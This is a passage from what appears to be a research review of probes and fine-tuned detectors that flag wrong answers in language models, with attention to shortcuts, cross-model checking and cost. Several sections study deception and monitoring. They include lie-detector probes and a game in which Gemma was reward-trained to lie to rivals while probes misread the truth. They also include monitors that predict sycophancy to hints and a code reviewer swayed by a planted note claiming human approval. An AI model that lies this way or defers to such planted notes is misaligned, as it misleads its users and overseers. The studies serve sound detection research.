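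Hopkins and colleagues' fine-tuned detector failed on new types of lie, which suggests that adapters may learn these corrections only for tasks in the training data. Raising the cut-off makes a probe accept fewer wrong answers, but also reject many correct ones. Azizian and colleagues tried to keep the share of wrong answers that a probe accepts on an unseen task below 30%. Their strictest method accepted 9% of wrong answers on average, but only 24% of correct ones.

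A developer who knows the tasks can train a separate probe for each one, which takes little compute, instead of using a joint probe or adapters. Azizian and colleagues found that hidden states from different tasks mostly form distinct clusters, so a simple classifier could select the probe for each input. Their task-specific probes did slightly better than a single probe trained on all the tasks.

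## Whether detectors read correctness or its surface correlates

Even when a developer trains a separate detector for each task, a high AUROC shows only that some feature separates wrong answers from correct ones. That feature may be a surface correlate, or shortcut, such as answer length or question difficulty. Suppose 80% of a model's wrong answers are long, compared with 20% of its correct ones. A detector that flags every long answer has an AUROC of 0.80, although it measures only length. Testing it on new questions from the same source won't reveal the problem, because length will predict errors equally well there.

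A linear probe can use any surface correlate of correctness that lies along a direction in the frozen hidden states. A fine-tuned detector can use those too and can also learn to compute others, so part of its higher AUROC may come from these additional correlates. For example, the lie detectors that Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned transferred mainly between types of lie that looked alike.

Published scores can hide such shortcuts. On RAGTruth, Dubanowska and colleagues found that published detectors for LLaMA-2 7B, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.75, did about as well as a rule that flags every description of structured data. ReDeEP, one of the leading detectors, scored 0.73 overall but 0.40 on the structured-data descriptions, which is worse than guessing.

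### Random labels

A probe can also succeed by memorising its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily this happens with probes that label words by part of speech. They gave each word a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. Because the tags are random, a probe can do well on this "control task" only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

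Selectivity is the difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task. The table shows results for ELMo, an early language model.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task but far better at memorising random tags, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

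The test works because the same words appear in training and testing. Error detectors are normally tested on new questions, and if each question had its own random label, any detector would score about 0.5 on them. A control task for error detection therefore needs to assign random labels to something that recurs, such as a topic.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by reading only a state's position. To control for this, the researchers trained other probes on labels shuffled among the states at each position, which kept each position's success rate but broke any other link between a state and its label. The real probes' AUROC was higher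 by an average of 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, so they were reading more than position.

The same method would suit error detection. A developer could shuffle the correctness labels within each topic, so that a control probe can learn only which topics have many errors. On RAGTruth, such a probe would probably do about as well as the rule that flags structured data.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because they give a word like "love" the same tag in every sentence, whether it is a noun or a verb. The best solution to a control task is pure memorisation, so control tasks may be a poor comparison for real language tasks.

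Results for fine-tuned detectors are even harder to interpret. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that uses the pretrained model itself as the classifier reached 74% accuracy on random tags. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, that made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A LoRA detector has millions of adjustable weights, so it could presumably memorise many random labels too. That would demonstrate its capacity to learn without showing what it learns from real labels.

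### Statements containing "not"

A more direct test changes the input so that a likely shortcut gives the wrong result. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's neural network probes for LLaMA 30B and tested them on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the range of the probes' accuracy over three late layers.

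| Test statements | Affirmative | Negated | Negated, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

The training data for the probes in the first two columns covered only other topics and contained few negations. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have got about 18% of the negated facts right, so these probes responded to it somewhat, but not correctly. The extra training included the affirmative versions of the test statements and labelled negations from the other topic, but the probes still did little better than guessing.

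Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned something that coincides with truth only in simple data. More varied training data can fix this failure. The classifier that Bürger and colleagues trained on affirmative and negated statements was 94% accurate on simple statements. But Levinstein and Herrmann list many other properties that a probe could learn instead of truth, including "true and commonly believed" and "true or asserted in textbooks". Researchers can label only statements whose truth they know, and most of those are in textbooks, so it is hard to build a dataset that separates being true from being in a textbook.

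Mistakes in the labels can make some other property predict them better than truth does. The scientific statements include the claim that humans have five senses, which many people believe but which isn't clearly true. If the dataset labels such claims as true, a probe that detects common belief will score higher than one that detects truth.

Training without labels doesn't solve the problem. Contrast-Consistent Search, a method from 2022, takes pairs of statements, one affirmative and one negated, and trains a probe to give them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that minimise

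(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term of the loss requires the probabilities given to a statement and its negation to add up to 1, and the second pushes one of them towards zero. A probe that detects truth can satisfy both, but so can one that gives every affirmative statement a 1 and every negated statement a 0. At the last layer, Levinstein and Herrmann's probes gave affirmative statements an average of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, even though the researchers had rescaled the hidden states to hide which statements were negated. Across the tests, the probes' accuracy was only 50% to 57%.

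### What the question alone gives away

When a detector judges a model's own answers, the most obvious shortcut is to rely on how difficult the question is. Kapoor and colleagues compare this to someone who speaks only English judging a friend who speaks many languages. The listener could recognise which language the friend is using and look up how often she makes mistakes in it, without understanding what she says.

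To test whether a detector can work this way, they swapped in incorrect answers but kept the original labels. If the model had correctly named Hartford as the capital of Connecticut, the new example might say "New Haven" but still be labeled "correct".

LoRA + Prompt still matched the frozen probe after this training, so judging questions must be enough to reach the probe's level. The fine-tuned detector's lead over the probe depended on seeing the real answers, which is good evidence that the lead did not come only from learning more shortcuts about questions. The detector could still have used shortcuts in the answers, such as their length or style.

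Despite this result, the frozen probe may have relied on more than the question, because two detectors can reach the same score in different ways and Kapoor and colleagues did not run the swap on the probe. But the sentence embeddings that matched the probe on open-ended questions mainly capture a text's topic and wording, so the probe's score on those questions is weak evidence that it detected correctness.

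How well a question's text predicts errors depends on the dataset. *HARISSA* includes a small language model, ModernBERT, trained to predict errors from that text alone. The table compares ModernBERT's AUROC with that of the linear probes on the retrained Qwen model.

| Detector | BBH (general reasoning) | MedQA (medical exams) |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, question only | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.81 | 0.63 |
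| Probe at the end of the answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

A text classifier that sees only the question scores 0.74 at detecting errors on BBH. BBH combines sixteen types of multiple-choice task, so much of this score may come from recognising the harder types. On MedQA, the question text is almost useless for predicting errors, so the answer probe's 0.83 there is much better evidence that it detects correctness than its 0.92 on BBH. The comparison doesn't rule out shortcuts in answer wording, because the text classifier doesn't see the answers.

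### Labels that the answer alone can't predict

Bhandari and colleagues tried to remove shortcuts by having their probes judge whether an added "True" or "False" correctly labeled the model's answer. For a question about the capital of Connecticut, a right or wrong answer can be paired with either word, which gives four kinds of example.

| Model's answer | Added word | Ordinary label | New label: does the word fit? |
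|---|---|---|---|
| Hartford | True | Correct | Yes |
| Hartford | False | Correct | No |
| New Haven | True | Wrong | No |
| New Haven | False | Wrong | Yes |

With equal numbers of each kind, neither the answer alone nor the added word alone predicts the new label. For example, a probe that uses only answer length will be right half the time.

They compared these balanced labels with ordinary "correct" and "wrong" labels, using neural network probes trained only on TriviaQA. The table shows the AUROC with ordinary labels first and balanced labels second.

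| Model | TriviaQA (familiar) | HaluEval (new) | PopQA (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.769 / 0.759 | 0.654 / 0.745 | 0.541 / 0.653 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.752 / 0.687 | 0.694 / 0.710 | 0.642 / 0.678 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.615 / 0.732 | 0.607 / 0.678 | 0.585 / 0.573 |

Ordinary labels worked better on familiar questions for two of the three models, while balanced labels worked better in five of the six transfers to new datasets. We would expect this pattern if ordinary labels let a probe learn shortcuts that work only on TriviaQA. The pattern is clearest in Gemma. Qwen doesn't fit it, since balanced labels worked better on familiar questions and slightly worse on PopQA.

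But balanced labels don't remove shortcuts completely, because a neural network can combine a shortcut with the added word. Suppose again that 80% of wrong answers and 20% of correct ones are long. A probe could predict that "True" fits after short answers and "False" fits after long ones, and it would be right 80% of the time.

Token position may also explain the better transfer, since the balanced probes took the hidden state at the added word and the ordinary probes took it at the end of the answer. The model may compare "True" with the answer when it processes that word, which would make correctness easier to detect. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that isolating the effect of the labels would require comparing both sets of labels at the same token.

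### When the model's judgement is wrong

A detector might also learn to predict whether the model would judge its own answer correct. This signal is less superficial than length and usually agrees with correctness, but it fails on wrong answers that the model would judge correct. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) tested this on four chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

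Lu sampled eight answers to each mathematics or film question and kept one correct and one wrong answer where both occurred. Lu then asked the model to judge whether each answer was correct, and used only pairs in which it was confident about both judgements. The informative cases are correct answers that the model judged wrong and wrong answers that it judged correct. Among these, a probe that detects correctness should rank the correct answers higher, while one that detects the model's judgement should rank the wrong answers higher.

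Lu fitted difference-of-means directions using only correctness labels, then tested directions from mathematics on film questions and vice versa. In all eight tests, the directions tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that it rejected, with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.87 for that reversed order. The directions came from hidden states at the end of the answer, before the model was asked about its belief.

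Lu also tried to isolate correctness by taking the difference between correct and wrong answers separately for those the model endorsed and those it rejected, then averaging the two. The resulting direction should not favour endorsed answers, but it too ranked the wrong but endorsed answers higher in every transfer, possibly because the model endorses correct answers more strongly than wrong ones, so splitting its judgements into "yes" and "no" doesn't fully remove their influence. A direction fitted to the model's judgements transferred as expected, and differences in answer length and probability did not explain why it transferred better.

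These are unusual cases, chosen because correctness and the model's judgement conflict, so they don't show how often a probe would fail in normal use. Lu also did not test neural network probes or fine-tuned detectors. But the results give a reason to expect linear probes to miss errors a model makes with high confidence.

Some language model errors may come from misleading patterns in the training data. For example, if people with a certain surname usually have a certain nationality in that data, the model may confidently assign that nationality to someone who doesn't have it. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) studies errors of this general kind in controlled experiments. It finds that models often make them with high confidence, that methods based on confidence or internal states have trouble detecting them, and that larger models still make them.

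### Truth and following instructions

When a model always follows instructions, a probe may be unable to distinguish a true answer from the answer the instructions call for. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this with a game. The prompt gives the model a secret number, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally but give the other number to a rival.

| Who asks | Secret number | Answer the game calls for |
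|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

The last two columns are identical in the ally rows, so a probe trained only on allies gets the same labels whether its designer wants it to detect the secret number or the required answer. In the rival rows the two columns are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for them must add up to 1.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied in every rival test. A linear probe trained on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the secret number on rival trials. The same probe had an AUROC of 0.994 for the required answer, and a new probe trained on both ally and rival trials recovered the secret number perfectly from the same hidden states. The first probe's low score therefore does not necessarily mean that the model had learned to hide the truth.

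Ordinary validation can't show whether a detector reads correctness or a surface correlate. In a related experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, two probes classified every ally trial correctly under the same prompt, but on rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

The game is much simpler than detecting errors in free text. Its main version states the secret number in the prompt, so the successful probe may just be reading a copy of it. Training on both kinds of trial also gave that probe about twice as many examples. But the ambiguity doesn't depend on these details. Error detectors usually learn from data in which the model is meant to answer correctly, so few of their examples distinguish a true answer from the answer the prompt asked for.

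### Statements that are neither true nor false

A probe with only two classes, true and false, also lacks a class for statements whose truth value the model could not know. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, created such statements from invented names, for example "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They tested 16 open models on these and on ordinary true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings.

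The two-class probes could abstain through conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a probe's score into a set of plausible labels. A statement counted as "neither" unless its set contained exactly one label. The probes still often classified invented statements confidently as true or false. If they had detected only whether the model's knowledge supports or contradicts a statement, invented statements should have scored between the two.

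Probes trained on all three classes did much better. The best one, sAwMIL, also searches for the relevant tokens instead of relying on the last token, and it transferred best to new topics. Its directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, which suggests that a low truth score doesn't always mean a statement is false.

The third class may introduce another shortcut, because names such as "Staakess" look unusual and a probe could learn to recognise unfamiliar spelling rather than the model's lack of knowledge. Testing on another topic wouldn't reveal this, because the invented statements in all three datasets use made-up words. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest checking the method on more natural examples, such as facts that emerged after the model's training.

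### What would be good evidence

No set of tests can rule out every property that might coincide with correctness, but some comparisons rule out many at once. Comparing a correct and a wrong answer to the same question, for example, rules out the question's topic, difficulty and wording. A detector that uses only the question must give both answers the same score, so its AUROC within such pairs is exactly 0.5. Lu's data contain pairs like this. The answers can still differ in length or style, so the developer should also match them on those features or compare the detector with a classifier that reads the full text.

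A second kind of evidence comes from cases where correctness conflicts with a likely substitute, such as negated statements or mistakes that the model endorses. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) tests logical consistency by putting affirmed or negated premises before a statement and checking whether a probe's scores change coherently. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend similar logical tests, along with training on one dataset and testing on another. They also suggest checking whether a detector can identify the incorrect part of an answer, since a detector that relies only on topic could not.

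Moving a model's hidden states along a probe's direction can show that the direction affects the output, but not that the probe reads correctness. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that some directions with a clear effect on the output still transferred poorly. In Jayabahu's game, one direction recovered the secret number perfectly, but moving the reward-trained Gemma model's hidden states along it made at most 2 of 1,000 lies truthful.

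A detector that relies on shortcuts can still be useful. If a model often fails at hard questions, a detector that flags answers to those questions will catch many errors for as long as the pattern lasts. But it can't help a user choose between two answers to the same question, and it may fail without warning when the questions change.

Most of these tests covered only one of the two methods. Kapoor and colleagues swapped the answers only for their fine-tuned detector, while the tests of negation, self-judgement and the ally-and-rival game used only probes. A fairer comparison would train a linear probe and a LoRA detector on the same answers, then test both on pairs of answers to the same question. If the LoRA detector's advantage were smaller on those pairs than on ordinary test data, part of its usual advantage would come from judging questions rather than answers.

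## Whether a model's own activations say more than its text

A detector can catch a wrong answer by using information about the correct answer or signs that the model was uncertain when it responded. Any capable model might contain information about the correct answer, but the signs of uncertainty may exist only inside the model that gave the wrong answer.

Some researchers think that knowledge matters most in judging whether an answer is correct. On this view, a capable model that reads the question and answer can do this about as well as a detector attached to the model that produced the answer, so that model's hidden states add little. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalized Correctness Models* that language models have little special knowledge of their own correctness.

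One argument for using activations is that text leaves out most of what a model computed to produce it. The model might give "Hartford" a probability of 51% in one case and 99% in another. A reader sees the same word both times, but the activations can show the difference.

Anyone who has the model, however, can reproduce its hidden states by running it again over the finished text, because the model computes them from that text. Oldfield and colleagues trained detectors on states reproduced this way and on states from the original run, and the results were nearly identical. The dispute is therefore about whether it matters which model processes the text.

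### Judging another model's answers

Kapoor and colleagues trained detectors on Mistral 7B and LLaMA-2 7B and tested each detector on the other model's answers. The Mistral detector had a higher AUROC on LLaMA-2's answers than LLaMA-2's own detector did. They concluded that confidence estimates are probably not specific to the model being judged, whereas Kadavath and colleagues had suggested that models are best at evaluating their own answers. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, one strong open model could check the answers of many others, including closed models whose hidden states outsiders can't read.

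But Mistral may have won because it knows more, even if LLaMA-2's hidden states contain useful signs that Mistral's don't. To separate the two effects, researchers need all four combinations of detector and writer. Let S(A, B) be the AUROC of a detector built on model A when it judges model B's answers. Suppose each score depends on how good the detector is, how easy the writer's answers are to judge, and a bonus for judging one's own answers. Then

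bonus = ½[S(A, A) + S(B, B) − S(A, B) − S(B, A)]

For example, if A scores 0.80 on its own answers and 0.78 on B's, while B scores 0.75 on its own and 0.73 on A's, the bonus is 0.02. Each model scores higher on its own answers than on the other's, even though A scores higher than B on B's answers.

Obeso and colleagues ran a larger version of this test with five models. They trained a LoRA detector on each model's long answers and applied it to the other models' answers. The AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of what detectors achieved on their own model's answers. They take this as a sign that the detectors mostly learn features of factuality that all the models share.

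A loss of 0.02 to 0.04 isn't trivial, since the LoRA detectors beat linear probes by only about 0.04 on long answers. Some of the loss may come from unfamiliar writing rather than from losing access to the activations of the model that wrote the answer, because each detector had trained only on its own model's answers. In the one reported case of training on another model's answers, a detector built on Mistral-Small-24B did about as well after training on answers from Llama-3.1-8B as after training on its own, with differences of at most 0.02.

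Detectors built on larger models did better on every model's answers, although they also had more adapter weights. Every detector did worse on answers from larger models, perhaps because those answers contained true facts that the detector's own model hadn't learned.

### Learning from many models' mistakes

Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether each model's answers to MMLU exam questions were correct. Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models' answers. Qwen also answers more MMLU questions correctly (83.5% against 78.3%), so its advantage probably comes from knowledge.

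To remove that advantage, they hid the answers and had the detectors predict success from the question alone. Qwen and Llama were then about equally good, with accuracies of 78.2% and 77.6% in the example they highlight. This is weak evidence that self-knowledge doesn't exist, because Llama gets 78.3% of the questions right, so always predicting "correct" would do about as well as either detector. An AUROC comparison would be more informative.

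They also trained a general detector, built on Qwen3-8B, on the graded answers of eight models, and compared it with Qwen3-8B detectors that were each trained on one model's answers. The table shows AUROC on MMLU.

| Writer of the answers | Detector trained on this writer only | Detector trained on eight writers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.857 | 0.890 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.811 | 0.865 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.835 | 0.867 |
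| Phi-3-mini (not among the eight) | 0.853 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B (not among the eight) | 0.876 | 0.877 |

The general detector did at least as well as the other detectors on every model's answers, including those from two models absent from its training data. A developer with few labels for a new model could therefore start with other models' graded answers. But the general detector had about eight times as many training examples as each of the others, which may explain much of its lead.

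The table provides less evidence about the value of hidden states. Only the Qwen3-8B row involves a detector built on the model that wrote the answers, and both detectors in that row have this advantage. The comparison does show that a model can judge answers well from their text without having written them. Xiao and colleagues found that the question, the chosen option and the wording of the full response each improved the predictions. Wording can help because responses sometimes express uncertainty, as in "I believe the answer is 4".

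### Questions on which models disagree

One model's hidden states can predict another model's errors without using the other model's text, because models tend to fail on the same questions. If Llama's hidden states indicate that Llama will get a question wrong, Gemma will probably get it wrong too.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict, from the question alone, whether Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-2-9B would answer correctly. For each target model, they compared a probe on its own hidden states with probes on the other models' states. They then looked separately at the questions that only one of the two models answered correctly. These were a minority, since the models' results matched on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions.

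On the full test sets, a probe on the target's own states had no consistent advantage. In a version that added the larger Qwen-3-32B, using the target's own states raised AUROC on factual questions by about 0.02 for Gemma, while the change for the other three models ranged from −0.014 to +0.002.

On the factual questions where models disagreed, the target model's own states were better by 0.015 to 0.034 in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and no better in the other. These figures are averages over layers, and the largest advantage at the best layer was 0.08. The advantage appeared for all four models, so one model having better features can't explain it. It was close to zero in early layers and grew from about a quarter to two fifths of the way up. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that it reflects whether the model retrieves the fact from memory, which varies between models.

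In mathematics, the target model's own activations gave no consistent advantage, even where the models disagreed. A problem's difficulty may depend mostly on its structure, which any of the models can detect.

The disagreement test overstates how useful a model's own activations would be in practice. It uses only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, so a sign that the outside model will succeed wrongly suggests that the target will too. Both kinds of probe also did much worse on these questions than on the full test sets. The result is good evidence that model-specific signs of error exist, but the full test sets better show how much a developer would gain from them.

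Ashuach and colleagues also asked how much of the question a probe needs. They reduced each question to its names and nouns, put these into a sentence of the form "This text discusses A, B, and C", and gave that sentence to the target model. New probes on the resulting states had to predict whether the model would answer the original question correctly. To measure how much of the signal survived, they used

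(AUROC from the description − 0.5) / (AUROC from the question − 0.5)

This share was 54% to 75% on the three factual datasets and 76% on MATH, whose technical terms can reveal how advanced a problem is. On GSM1K, a set of school-level word problems, the AUROC fell to about 0.49. Knowing that a problem mentions a savings account doesn't help predict whether the model will get it right. For factual questions, much of what probes detect before the answer seems to be the model's familiarity with the people and things in the question.

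*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports a stronger advantage for a model's own activations, though its probes predict a different property, the mode of response that a 70-billion-parameter model falls into. Probes on that model's later layers had a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) of 0.83 to 0.87, while a probe on a one-billion-parameter model that hadn't written the responses reached 0.72. The paper acknowledges that the larger model may just read the prompt in more detail, so a fair test would use an outside model of the same size.

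### Replaying the same conversation

Oldfield and colleagues kept the model the same and changed how it read the conversation. Their monitors were LoRA adapters that switched on only after the conversation ended.

In the main task, a model read a forum post and answered with one letter whether the post's author was in the wrong. The prompt included a hint, such as a user's remark that the author seemed to be at fault. Oldfield and colleagues also ran each case without the hint. They kept the cases where the model gave the hinted answer, and the monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. In a second task, a model reviewed a proposed code change. The file contained a planted note saying that a human had already approved the change, and the monitor had to predict whether the model would have rejected the change without the note.

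They trained and tested one monitor on the original conversation and three others on altered copies:

- a paraphrase of the post or instructions
- the original words, with the whole conversation packed into a single user message
- the original conversation, preceded by a note saying that it was a replay

All four had to predict what happened in the original run. The table gives the average AUROC over five training runs. It also includes two simpler methods: asking the model without training it, and using the gap between the log-probabilities of the two possible answers in the original run.

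| What the detector uses | Posts, Qwen3-14B | Posts, Qwen3-32B | Posts, Gemma 4 12B | Posts, Gemma 4 31B | Code, Qwen3-14B | Code, Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversation | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Copy with a replay note | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Copy in a single message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
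| Log-probability gap | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| The model's reply, untrained | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

The monitor on the original conversation beat the best altered copy every time, but only by 0.004 to 0.014, and its lead for Gemma 4 12B on the posts could be due to chance. The paraphrase did worst on the posts, by 0.07 to 0.10. Paraphrasing also removes the exact wording, so this result doesn't show that the original computation is valuable. The two copies that keep the wording give a better comparison.

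The gap between the log-probabilities of the two answers did surprisingly well on the posts. If the model gave the hinted answer a probability of 55%, the gap was only 0.2, and the hint may well have changed the answer. At 99%, the gap was 4.6, and the model would probably have given the same answer without the hint. On the code task, the gap was nearly useless for Qwen. For Gemma, it did slightly better than the trained monitor, but that monitor had much less training data there, and the difference could also be chance.

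The original conversation mattered more when the model's behaviour was sensitive to wording. For 13% to 17% of the posts in the test sets, paraphrasing changed whether the hint affected the model's answer. All the detectors did worse on these posts, and the AUROC of the log-probability gap was up to 0.275 lower than on the rest. On these posts, the monitor on the original conversation had the highest average AUROC for every model, often with a larger lead than on the full test set. With Qwen3-14B, the original conversation also helped a monitor predict, before the model had seen a hint, whether the hint would change its answer.

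These results don't show that an outside reader would do nearly as well, because the same model processed every copy and probably computed much the same things each time. The labels also concern sycophancy and planted instructions rather than factual error. Knowing the right answer doesn't reveal whether a hint swayed the model, but it helps a lot in judging whether an answer is correct. An outside model should therefore be at less of a disadvantage, or even have an advantage, in detecting errors.

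### Errors that a model repeats every time

Outside knowledge should help most when the model that wrote the answer gives no sign of uncertainty. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied self-consistent errors, wrong answers that a model repeats every time it is asked. They took the model's most likely answer to a question and sampled 15 more. They counted the first answer as a self-consistent error if it was wrong and all 15 samples meant the same thing as it did.

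The definition includes cases where the model gives the right answer some probability. They sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. If a model gives a wrong one-word answer a probability of 90% and the right one 10%, each sample has a 98.8% chance of being wrong. The chance that all 15 samples are wrong is then 83%, compared with 21% at the usual temperature of 1.

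Larger models make fewer errors, but a larger share of their errors is self-consistent. On TriviaQA, that share was 5% for a Llama model with one billion parameters and 32% for one with 70 billion. Some of these errors repeat common misconceptions. For example, one model named aluminium as the lightest widely used structural metal, as many websites do, though the answer is magnesium.

Tan and colleagues tested four kinds of detector on four models and two datasets. They made separate test sets for self-consistent errors and other errors, with equal numbers of each so that the probes had the same number of examples to learn from. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC.

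| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Disagreement among sampled answers | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Neural network probe on the writer | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| The same probe plus a second model | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

All four kinds of detector did worse on self-consistent errors. Detection by sampling had to fail because these errors are by definition the ones on which samples agree. It can even do worse than guessing, because samples sometimes vary when the main answer is correct. The probe's decline is more informative because the probe doesn't depend on sampling and had labels for this kind of error.

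The last row of the table is their cross-model probe. A second model, the verifier, reads the question and the writer's answer, and a separate probe scores the verifier's hidden states. The combined score is

(1 − λ) × writer's score + λ × verifier's score

They chose λ on validation data, but an equal average (λ = 0.5) also worked well. For example, if a wrong answer gets an error score of 0.2 from the writer's probe and 0.9 from the verifier's, the average is 0.55. Adding a verifier raised AUROC by an average of 0.057 on self-consistent errors and 0.028 on other errors.

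The verifier helps because different models seldom make the same self-consistent errors. Llama3.1-70B shared only 5% of the self-consistent errors that Qwen2.5-7B made on TriviaQA. Using Llama3.1-70B as the verifier raised the AUROC on these errors from 0.87 to 0.95, while a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised it only to 0.88.

This pattern suggests that the writer often lacks the information needed to detect the error. If its hidden states contained clear evidence against the answer, a probe trained on such errors should have found more of it, and a verifier with more relevant information would have added less. Averaging two probes can also reduce noise, but that alone wouldn't explain why the gain was twice as large on self-consistent errors. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the writer's probe remained well above chance and Tan and colleagues did not test whether a fine-tuned detector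 could extract more from the same model.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of how a model can be wrong without any internal sign of it. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. A model can use that association to say correctly that he studied there or wrongly that he was born there. The computation is much the same in both cases, so the hidden states may be too.

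To find errors driven by an association with the name in the question, they blocked the model's attention to that name and measured how much its predictions changed. They classified an error as an association error if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. On LLaMA-3-8B, existing detectors had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.69 on these errors, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 on the rest. Association errors were much more common for famous subjects than for obscure ones, so they may be a large share of the errors that ordinary users meet. Association errors aren't necessarily self-consistent, and neither research group measured how many errors are both.

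Cheang and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to refuse questions it would otherwise get wrong, while still answering those it got right. It then refused 82% of the questions where the error wasn't driven by an association, but only 33% of those where it was. Refusing a question is a different task from scoring an answer, but the result suggests that fine-tuning also has trouble with association-driven errors. To catch them, a developer may gain more from a second model that knows the facts than from a more powerful detector on the first model.

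## Cost, side effects and the designs in between

A second model has to read every answer it checks, so if it is as large as the first, the developer pays to run two large models instead of one. A linear probe avoids this expense by using hidden states that the first model has already computed. A developer using a fine-tuned detector can leave the adapters on while the model writes, which adds very little expense but changes the answers, or run the retrained model separately, which leaves the answers unchanged but requires a second reading of each one.

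### Detecting errors while the model writes

A detector that runs while the model is writing can stop a bad answer before the user sees it. Obeso and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, by replacing an answer with "I don't know" as soon as the detector scored any token above 0.5. Llama-3.3-70B then attempted 19% of the questions instead of 76%, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 28% to 50%. Per 1,000 questions, wrong answers fell from about 549 to 95, but correct answers also fell, from 212 to 96.

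They used LoRA detectors for this, which means that the adapters were part of the model that wrote the answers. To measure the side effects on Llama-3.1-8B, they tested its accuracy on MMLU exam questions and had GPT-4.1 compare its replies with the original model's. They also measured the average KL divergence, or difference, between the two models' next-token predictions. Training minimised

(1 − λ) × detection loss + λ × penalty

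where the penalty was either for predicting text poorly or for changing the original model's predictions.

| Detector | AUROC on long answers | MMLU | Replies preferred to the original's | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe (model unchanged) | 0.854 | 70.9% | 50.0% | 0 |
| LoRA, no penalty | 0.894 | 63.4% | 35.9% | 0.105 |
| LoRA, text-prediction penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.894 | 67.4% | 34.4% | 0.050 |
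| LoRA, text-prediction penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.888 | 72.1% | 47.2% | 0.061 |
| LoRA, changed-prediction penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.894 | 67.6% | 32.5% | 0.051 |
| LoRA, changed-prediction penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.890 | 71.2% | 52.8% | 0.005 |

Without a penalty, LoRA raised AUROC by 0.040 but lowered the model's MMLU score by 7.5 points. A strong penalty on changed predictions kept 90% of the AUROC gain and left the MMLU score roughly unchanged. The preference rate of 52.8% probably doesn't mean the replies improved. At λ = 0.9999, where the model should have been almost unchanged, the rate was 46.3%, so differences of a few points may be noise.

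Most of Obeso and colleagues' LoRA results, including those that beat linear probes on every test set, come from detectors trained with the weak text-prediction penalty. If a developer left such a detector on while the model wrote, its replies would lose to the original model's in about two of every three comparisons. Using the strong penalty on changed predictions instead avoids this and lowers AUROC by only 0.004, so most of LoRA's lead doesn't depend on making the model's replies worse, at least for Llama-3.1-8B.

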